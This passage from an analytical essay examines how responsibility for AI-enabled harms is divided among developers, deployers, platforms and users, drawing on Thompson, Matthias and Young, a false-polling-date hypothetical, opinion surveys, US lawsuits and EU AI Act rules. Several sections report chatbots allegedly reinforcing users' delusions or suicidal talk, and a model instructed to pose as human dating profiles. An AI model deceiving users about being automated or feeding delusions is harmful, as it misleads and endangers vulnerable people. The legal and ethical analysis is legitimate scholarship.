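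Social media companies are the most similar to generative AI companies, because both run a continuing service and can detect and ban suspicious accounts. Social media companies' usual defence is that they only carry what other people have made. A generative AI company cannot use that defence when its model writes the false story or produces the cloned voice, even if the idea came entirely from the user.

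## How should responsibility be divided among developer, deployer, platform and user?

A false message often passes through a developer's model, a deployer's app and a platform before it reaches a voter. The developer can say it only trained a general model, the deployer that it only built an app, and the platform that it only carried what a customer sent. The user can say the AI wrote the message. All of these claims may be true, and the voter may still find nobody who will take responsibility for the message.

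### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether that official had acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

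Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of dividing responsibility to computing in 1996, and she, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues updated her argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They point out that one company now often trains a model for general use and another adapts it to a particular job. If the first company never made clear which jobs the model was suitable for, it may deserve part of the blame when the second company's product does harm. They also repeat Nissenbaum's answer to people who blame the computer, which is that it may play a part in the harm, as a bullet does in a shooting, but it doesn't intend anything.

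Responsibility is harder to divide for general-purpose models. The developer and deployer of a single-purpose system often build it together, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from any eventual harm. There may also be several deployers in one chain, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that none of the parties fully understands how the whole system works.

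These difficulties excuse less than they seem to. Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it also excuses each possible replacement, so nobody is ever responsible. Ignorance also doesn't excuse an executive who should have expected the kind of mistake that occurred. Describing the harm precisely makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Even if nobody in particular caused "election misinformation", someone decided to release a campaign app that didn't check polling dates.

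### When nobody was in control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

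Matthias argues that this arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The owner didn't tell it to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which may depart from a user's instructions because of an error or because a third party has planted its own.

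Deliberate misuse is usually a problem of many hands rather than a responsibility gap, because someone intended the result and the model produced it. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, asked for invented news and got it. The open question is who else shares responsibility with the person who misused the model.

A responsibility gap is more plausible when a shop's chatbot invents a refund rule that nobody wanted. Even then, the shop should expect some false answers and take precautions against them. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling an unpredictable machine without a proper warning. A true gap would exist only if nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of outcome, and most of the chatbot errors described so far were of a kind that could have been expected.

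### Blame and the duty to prevent

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who are not to blame for past harm can still have a duty to prevent future harm, even if they have done nothing wrong. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she proposed a "social connection model", in which people are responsible because they take part in the social processes that produce an injustice. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) traces the idea to the campaign against sweatshops, in which shoppers felt responsible for the conditions of distant garment workers, although buying a shirt is not in itself wrong. Young thought the shoppers shared a political responsibility to work together for change, which she distinguished from moral or legal responsibility for the harm.

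On this view, a platform that took reasonable care and still carried a false message may deserve no blame for it, but should help stop the next one. It can accept that duty without admitting fault, which may make it more willing to cooperate.

However, a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to watch for faults in how an organisation works and get them corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if nothing changes. These people should be independent and well informed, which is difficult because those who know an organisation best often depend on it. Young's model also does not fit misuse perfectly, since it was meant for injustices that arise largely from ordinary, accepted behaviour, whereas a fraud has a culprit. A company that talks only about future improvements may be avoiding questions about its past conduct.

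### Four rules and one false message

People can divide responsibility by how much each party contributed to the harm, how much control it had, how much it gained, or how easily it could have prevented the harm. A hypothetical case shows how differently these rules can assign responsibility.

A campaign consultant who wants to keep an opponent's supporters from voting uses an app that writes political messages with another company's model. The model normally flags doubtful claims about voting, but the app company, against the model developer's advice, has configured it to accept whatever facts customers supply. The consultant enters a false date, and the app produces a message in English and three other languages saying the election has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. A platform holds the message for an hour, then delivers it to 200,000 people. As a result, 400 people miss the vote, and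 the county spends $100,000 correcting the message.

The campaign, which knows nothing about the lie, pays the consultant $20,000. The consultant pays $4,000 of that to the platform and $1,000 to the app company. The app company pays the developer $100.

**Causal contribution.** All 400 people would have voted if the consultant had not lied. They would also have voted if the platform had not carried the lie, assuming that no other service could have reached them in time. The consultant could have written the English version without help but not the translations, which misled 100 people, so the app company and the developer were each necessary for 100 of the lost votes. These numbers add up to 1,000 because each lost vote is counted once for every party that was necessary for it. If the county's bill is divided in proportion, the consultant and the platform pay 40% each, and the app company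 and the developer pay 10% each.

This treats unknowingly delivering a lie as equal to inventing it. The result also depends on how we count contributions. If we ask whose work went into the message, instead of what would have happened without that work, all four parties contributed to all 400 lost votes and each bears a quarter of the responsibility.

Ranking the four parties by control puts the consultant first, followed by the app company, the platform and the developer, but it doesn't give percentage shares of responsibility. The consultant chose the claim and knew it was false. The app company removed a protection and could read every request. The platform had an hour to stop the message. The developer had given good advice and saw only a stream of requests from the app.

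**Benefit.** After paying the others, the consultant keeps $15,000, the platform $4,000, the app company $900 and the developer $100. If each paid in proportion to what it kept, the developer would owe only 0.5% of the bill, however careless it had been. If the 400 votes decided the election, the candidate would have gained the most despite having done nothing.

One rule assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The consultant could have prevented it at no cost by telling the truth, which is a good reason to blame the consultant. But someone determined to lie won't take precautions against lying, so the rule is useful mainly for choosing among the companies. Suppose any of three checks would have caught the message. The app company could compare dates with an official list for $2,000 a year. The developer would need $100,000 because its check would have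 to cover elections everywhere, and the platform would need $300,000 to check every message about voting.

The app company can do the check most cheaply if it is the only one of its kind. But if 60 such apps use the same model, their separate checks cost a total of $120,000, and it is cheaper for the developer to check once. The platform's check costs the most, but it would also catch lies that people write without AI.

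| Rule | Consultant | App company | Developer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Control | Largest share | Second largest | Smallest | Third largest |
| Benefit | $75,000 | $4,500 | $500 | $20,000 |
| Cheapest prevention, one app | Set aside | $100,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cheapest prevention, 60 apps | Set aside | Nothing | $100,000 | Nothing |

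The rules disagree most about the app company, which would owe very little if responsibility were divided by profit but could have stopped the message most easily. I would use different rules for different purposes. Blame is best judged by what each party controlled and knew, which puts most of it on the consultant and a good deal on the app company, which ignored a warning. Ease of prevention is a better guide to who should act next. If dozens of apps switch off the same protection, the developer should stop letting them do so, even though it deserves little blame for this message. How much each party benefited matters mainly when the consultant can't pay in full and someone else has to cover the rest.

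The company that can prevent harm most cheaply may have little reason to do so. In this case, the developer would pay for the check and the county would save money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among competing developers. A company that slows down to make its model safer bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others.

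### Giving up control on purpose

A problem with dividing blame by control is that a developer could reduce its share by giving control away. Suppose the app company had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its refusals. The developer would have earned nothing from the app and had no control over it.

The best argument for holding developers less responsible is that others have taken over the decisions. Matthias's account of the manual supports this, since an operator who alters a machine can't expect its manufacturer to answer for the result. It would also be unfair to blame developers for messages they could neither see nor stop. If they had to answer indefinitely for everything strangers did with their models, few would publish any. Researchers would lose the chance to inspect them, and small organisations would depend more on a few large companies.

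The best argument for holding an open-weight developer more responsible is that it gave up control deliberately. Matthias excuses a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and the technician can't do anything about it. The developer is more like a driver who gets drunk before setting off, and who may be unable to steer properly at the time of the crash but could have decided not to drive. Because the developer can't recall copies of the weights, releasing them calls for more care than launching a service it can change the next day.

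Open release also moves the cost of prevention from the developer to app companies. The developer's $100,000 check would no longer be reliable, because users could remove it. Sixty honest app companies would have to spend a total of $120,000 on their own checks, and a dishonest company wouldn't add any.

A developer chooses whether to publish a model but loses control over how people use it afterwards, so it should answer mainly for what it knew, or could have found out by testing, on the day of release. If it tested the model carefully, explained which uses were unsuitable and had good reason to expect little added harm, it isn't to blame merely because a consultant later used the model to lie. If it skipped the tests, it shares the blame for the kinds of misuse they would have revealed, even years later. After release, the developer should still warn people about faults it discovers, stop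 distributing a dangerous version and avoid repeating the mistake in the next model.

### Whom the public holds responsible

Surveys suggest that people expect governments and AI companies to do most to prevent harm. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) asked 960 Americans who should address the potential harms of generative AI. People answered in their own words and could name more than one group.

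| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| People who use the systems | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

About 30% said that dealing with harm should be a shared effort. Only 12% chose users, but the other 88% might still blame someone who lied to voters. The question was who should deal with harm, not who was to blame for it, and in most of the scenarios they had just read, participants had to imagine themselves as ordinary users. The sample was also unusual, since 93% already used generative AI.

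Li and colleagues mention two earlier studies with different results. In one, people overwhelmingly blamed either the developers or the users when an algorithm caused harm. In the other, American adults gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. These results may be consistent, since people could blame users for a particular harm and still want governments to prevent future ones. But the studies asked different questions, so it is hard to be sure.

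In *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (2026), most of the German secondary school students surveyed wanted politicians, companies and developers to share responsibility. One student reasoned that developers can prevent harmful applications from being built at all.

The way writers describe AI seems to have little effect on whom readers hold responsible for its harms, at least in the short term. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans rank the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. Reading articles that described AI in human terms made no clear difference to the rankings. A smaller group read about catastrophic dangers from AI and became more negative about its effect on society, but did not noticeably change how they ranked users or companies.

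Experts hold developers more responsible than users. Saeri's team surveyed 272 AI specialists about 24 risks in late 2025. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert rated developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing the risk, and governments and regulators scored about as high. Users received "moderate" ratings at most. But the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, so we can't tell from a high score which of these the experts had in mind.

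Neither of the American surveys (960 and 815 participants) distinguished developers from deployers or included questions specifically about platforms. A more useful survey would describe a single case, such as the consultant's false message, and have separate questions about who deserves blame, who should pay the county and who should prevent similar messages.

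## Can people who are harmed sue the company?

A company can be partly to blame for a harm without being legally liable to the victim. In the United States, a claimant must bring a recognised legal claim for the injury and then overcome several defences, starting with an immunity that Congress created for online services in 1996. The European Union is about to make some claims easier, but only for a short list of injuries.

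Most American rulings on generative AI so far have come on motions to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. A claimant who survives the motion can continue the case but hasn't yet proved anything.

| Case | Allegation | Main ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida | A companion chatbot's design contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Judge let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims continue, May 2025 | Company agreed to settle, January 2026 |
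| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California | ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with a 16-year-old who later died | None yet on whether OpenAI is liable | Pending with 32 other suits |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, May 2025 | OpenAI won |
| *Doe v. X.AI*, California | Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas | Pending |
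| *Bouck v. Meta*, California | Meta's AI tools wrote parts of fraudulent investment ads | Judge rejected Meta's immunity defence, March 2026 | Dismissed in June on another ground |

### Does the output come from "another" provider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on X, the victim can sue the user but not X. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a website that helps to write a libel has no immunity for it.

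Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it gives AI companies no immunity because chatbots compose their own answers, Reason reports. The companies can reply that a model only remixes what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the falsehood had never appeared anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Reason also raises the odder possibility of a court treating the chatbot itself as a content provider separate from the company. The law professor Eugene Volokh has warned that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

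In two rulings issued on the same day in March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg distinguished between writing content and spreading it. Both cases concerned Facebook ads that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks at inflated prices. The law professor Eric Goldman compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that a Meta tool had generated some of the ads' text and images. Seeborg held that although the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta". He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had promoted ads the scammers wrote.

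By this reasoning, if a propagandist pastes a chatbot's article into Facebook, Facebook is immune and the chatbot's developer probably isn't. xAI is also in a weak position, because Grok generated the pictures that people are suing over. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Amy Miller, 2026) describes a suit that could test this, in which three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material.

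A company can win even without immunity. In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because of the same argument that had defeated Meta's Section 230 defense. If Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July.

### Free speech and libel

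In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. Courts have long protected artists and publishers in this way. In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. According to the National Law Review, the judge in *Garcia* accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she also kept Google in the case. The family had argued that Google co-created the technology.

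Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports the settlement, which means that no higher court will review that ruling. Later claimants may do better to challenge design features than particular statements. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a court that took this approach with social media, holding that the Supreme Court's protection of platforms' editorial choices did not settle whether companies can be liable for harmful design. Design is harder to separate from speech with chatbots, because a companion chatbot that pressures users to stay when they try to leave does so entirely through words, whereas an endless feed keeps people scrolling whatever it contains.

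*Walters* shows how an ordinary libel claim can fail. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A judge let Walters's case continue in January 2024 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*) but ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) gives two of the reasons. ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken its answer as fact, and OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed that it had not been careless.

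The first reason is persuasive on these facts, since OpenAI argued that Riehl knew the accusation was false. It would be much less so if an employer had believed the answer and withdrawn a job offer. OpenAI's warnings may also conflict with its marketing. Its terms stated that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but eight state attorneys general who sued the company on 14 October 2026 accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If a court finds that the marketing outweighed the warnings, the warnings should count for less in a libel case too.

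### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it took every care. American courts have generally applied this rule to objects, not ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms, needed liver transplants and sued the publisher. A chatbot's bad advice is like the contents of that book, but the lack of a working age check is more like a defect in a machine.

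The judge in *Garcia* relied on this difference when she let the product claims continue only so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Lawyers disagree about how much this decided. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the court as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open. Both readings are defensible because the ruling let the claims continue but was not a final finding about the app.

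The *Raine* litigation may produce a firmer answer. California has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT. There were 12 when The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed them in June, and 33 by December. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect.

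A 2023 ruling in California gives OpenAI some support. The judge, who was handling similar suits against social media companies, held that their platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. The ChatGPT families have also pleaded negligence. If a court followed that ruling in their cases, they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, not merely that ChatGPT was unsafe.

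The people suing xAI have also pleaded several legal theories at once. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists design defects, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and misuse of a person's likeness among the claims in *Doe*. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in New York in January 2026. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* uses her case to examine the design-defect theory. The defamation and likeness claims don't depend on whether a court decides that Grok is a product.

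Victims who use X face another problem, because they may have agreed to its terms of service. xAI relied on those terms when it moved to halt *Doe*. According to KQED, the plaintiffs replied that one of them had joined in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later changes. Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent on this point and that the design of the sign-up screen matters a great deal. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI lost the motion.

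Other claims against xAI are at an earlier stage and are still only allegations. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that the company feeds abusive pictures back into Grok's training. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November.

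### When someone else did the harm

A claimant must also prove that the company's conduct caused the injury. Under American law, a later crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. Judges have often held that suicide breaks the chain too. In *Raine*, OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

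The defence is stronger when the user attacks somebody else. A woman suing over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Much will depend on what the conversations contained. If he described his plan, OpenAI's systems at least had the information. If he asked only ordinary questions about guns and opening hours, it is hard to see what should have alerted the company.

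Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions, including that she was spying on him. Adams's estate is suing in state court and Soelberg's in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. He was deciding whether it overlapped too much with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on what caused the deaths.

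A company can foresee harm much more easily when it has been warned about a particular user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had harassed her after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes her claim that OpenAI had designed the model "to never say no". OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. A judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs may show who is right. The order protected her in the meantime, but the judge did not find OpenAI liable.

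xAI has gone further than blaming users and has sued one. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company accuses a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. A victory would establish that he broke xAI's terms, but it wouldn't show that xAI had taken reasonable precautions.

### Aiding and abetting

Claimants can also allege that a company aided and abetted the wrongdoer. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2023. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group recruit on their services. Under the Court's test, someone must have committed a wrong, the defendant must have been generally aware that it was playing a part in illegal activity, and it must have knowingly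 given substantial help with the wrong itself.

The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services, but the Court held that this wasn't enough to make them liable, because they had treated the group like any other user and merely failed to stop it. The claimants needed to show that the companies had consciously and culpably participated in the attack. The weaker the link between the companies' help and the attack, the more evidence of intent the claimants would have needed. The Court left room for liability where a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

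Two later rulings also favoured suppliers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers by selling through dealers they knew were careless or dishonest. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), it held that an internet provider was not liable for music piracy merely for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirates. The claimant had to show that the provider encouraged the piracy or tailored its service to it. *Cox* is a copyright case and *Taamneh* interprets an anti-terrorism law, so neither strictly governs a claim about AI fraud, but judges will probably take their reasoning into account.

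This standard is much narrower than the moral one Lepora and Goodin propose, under which people can be complicit in wrongs they didn't know about but should have. A developer that bans propagandists when it finds them is far from meeting it. A voice-cloning company that keeps a fraudster's account open after a bank has reported him comes much closer. The allegation about Grok's "spicy mode" describes what sounds like a tailored service, but a mode built for nudity is not necessarily built for nudity without consent, as xAI will presumably argue.

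It is less clear whether a company knows about content that only its software has reviewed. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no human had reviewed the fraudulent ads. Judge Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software for the job. Goldman thinks the judge skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. That question would matter in a case like the Chinese dating apps, where Claude's reasoning in a few exchanges showed that it had recognised the harm. If courts treated all such reasoning as the company's own knowledge, developers would have a reason to make their models less likely to recognise harm.

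### The suit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an injunction (a court order) to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks and on the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity.

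The groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, among them developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. The law suits them because they don't have to prove that a particular product injured a particular person. But they can't win damages under it, and private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court eased that requirement in 2023 by letting organisations count resources they had diverted to fight a practice as a loss.

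The theory's main weakness is that claimants who call a practice unlawful have to identify another law it breaks, and no general American law forbids building a more capable model. They could instead argue that the practice is unfair, but a judge may think legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. As of the day after the groups filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

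### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU a question still disputed in the United States. Member states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can bring an old system under the new ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, so a company that builds a paid app on such a model can be liable even when the model's developer is not.

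A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the needs of the people the product is meant for. A companion chatbot for teenagers would therefore face a stricter test than a coding tool.

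Because outsiders can rarely examine a model's training, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the damage, or both. Companies can rebut all these presumptions.

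The directive is much narrower in the harms it covers. It applies to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes purely financial loss, violations of privacy and discrimination. The grandmother who sent $10,000 to a cloned voice could not use the directive to recover her money. A woman shown undressed in a fake image made with Grok could use it only for a condition such as diagnosed depression, not for the humiliation. Both would have to rely on national law for the harms the directive excludes. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

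The directive does not reduce a company's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. This helps victims of misuse only if they can show that the product itself was defective.

The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the older rules to a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. It held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. AI companies will probably compare their chatbots' answers to the column. Claimants can reply that the system producing those answers is software, and that it is defective if it keeps giving dangerous advice. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments.

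### Why harm to public debate rarely leads to a case

Claimants in both the United States and Europe have the best chance when a company's own product physically or psychologically injures an identifiable person, especially a child using a companion chatbot. In the United States, claims over sexual images are the next strongest, because the victim is obvious and the company generated the picture. Libel claims can succeed only if a reader believed the falsehood and the company was at fault. Fraud victims have real losses, but their claims against the developer usually fail unless the developer knew about the particular fraudster or its model helped write the lie.

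People who think AI propaganda has damaged public debate have almost no chance of suing successfully. American federal courts require a concrete, personal injury, and a grievance that everyone shares doesn't qualify. Causation would be just as hard to prove. Even Velez and colleagues, who controlled the chatbot and tracked every participant, could barely detect an effect from covert persuasion. A voter trying to prove the effect of one network of fake websites would have far less evidence.

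Even with proof, a lawsuit could fail because much of the content is lawful. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false, and much propaganda consists of true claims attributed to invented people. The damages might also be too small for anyone to sue alone, for example if a court valued the harm at a dollar a person. A class action would pool the claims, but each member might have to show that they had seen the material and believed it.

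These barriers are partly reasonable. If citizens could sue whenever they thought someone had misled the public, politicians and their supporters would use the courts against newspapers and one another. But they also mean a company can face a large claim for harming one teenager and none for slightly misleading ten million voters.

A lawsuit is more feasible when a political lie injures particular people. A candidate can sue over a fabricated recording, but in the United States a public figure must show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In the earlier example, 400 people each lost the chance to vote and could identify the message responsible. They would have a good case against the consultant who lied about the date. To sue the app company, they would have to argue that it was negligent, pointing to the warnings it had switched off.

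## What must companies do by law before harm occurs?

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, which matters most for propaganda because its victims can rarely sue. The European Union has detailed preventive rules for generative AI, the United States leaves most such rules to its states, and China requires nearly everyone who handles AI-made content to label it.

### Who has which duty in Europe

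In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever offers an AI system under its own name, and a "deployer" is a professional user of one. A company that offers its own chatbot app is the app's provider even if the app is built on another developer's model, and a campaign consultant who uses the app for work is a deployer.

| Duty | Whom it binds | In force since | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep manipulative and exploitative AI systems off the market and out of use | Providers and professional users | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
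| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, and put hidden marks in its output | Providers | 2 August 2026, but 2 December for marks from older systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text | Professional users | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
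| Keep "nudification" systems off the market and out of use | Providers and professional users | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Assess and reduce risks to elections and other public goods | Very large platforms and search engines | August 2023 for the first group | 6% |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit for a large company and the lower one for a small company.

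### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative AI systems only if five conditions hold. A useful test is whether the ban would have covered the Chinese studio that passed off thousands of chatbot personas as real singles, if the studio had offered its dating apps in Europe.

1. Somebody must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The studio did.
2. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The studio told Claude never to admit that it was automated, which is plainly deceptive.
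3. The aim or effect must be to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. People who think they are paying to talk to a woman can't make an informed decision about paying to talk to software.
4. People must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Many users presumably bought coins only because they believed the profiles.
5. The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A few euros spent on coins would hardly qualify, but a lonely person's savings might.

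Most political persuasion doesn't meet the fifth condition. When Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, the chatbots clearly changed what some people did, but signing a petition about animal welfare doesn't significantly harm anyone. A message that gives a false polling date is more likely to meet the condition, since it deceives people into staying at home on election day.

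The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers both hidden influence and subliminal techniques that people know about but can't resist. A separate clause bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. An authority using that clause must still show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not deception. That makes the clause easier to use against a companion chatbot that exploits a teenager's dependence.

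Neither clause fits the writing tools that slightly shift the opinions in people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU law may be insufficient for these tools. These small shifts may add up across a network, but it would be hard to show that any one edit caused significant harm.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. If a model may pose "systemic risk", its developer must assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangers these developers must address, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control.

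A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signatories must examine whether a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI signed the code, so in Europe it must still assess this risk, which its own Preparedness Framework no longer tracks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign and must show by other means that it complies.

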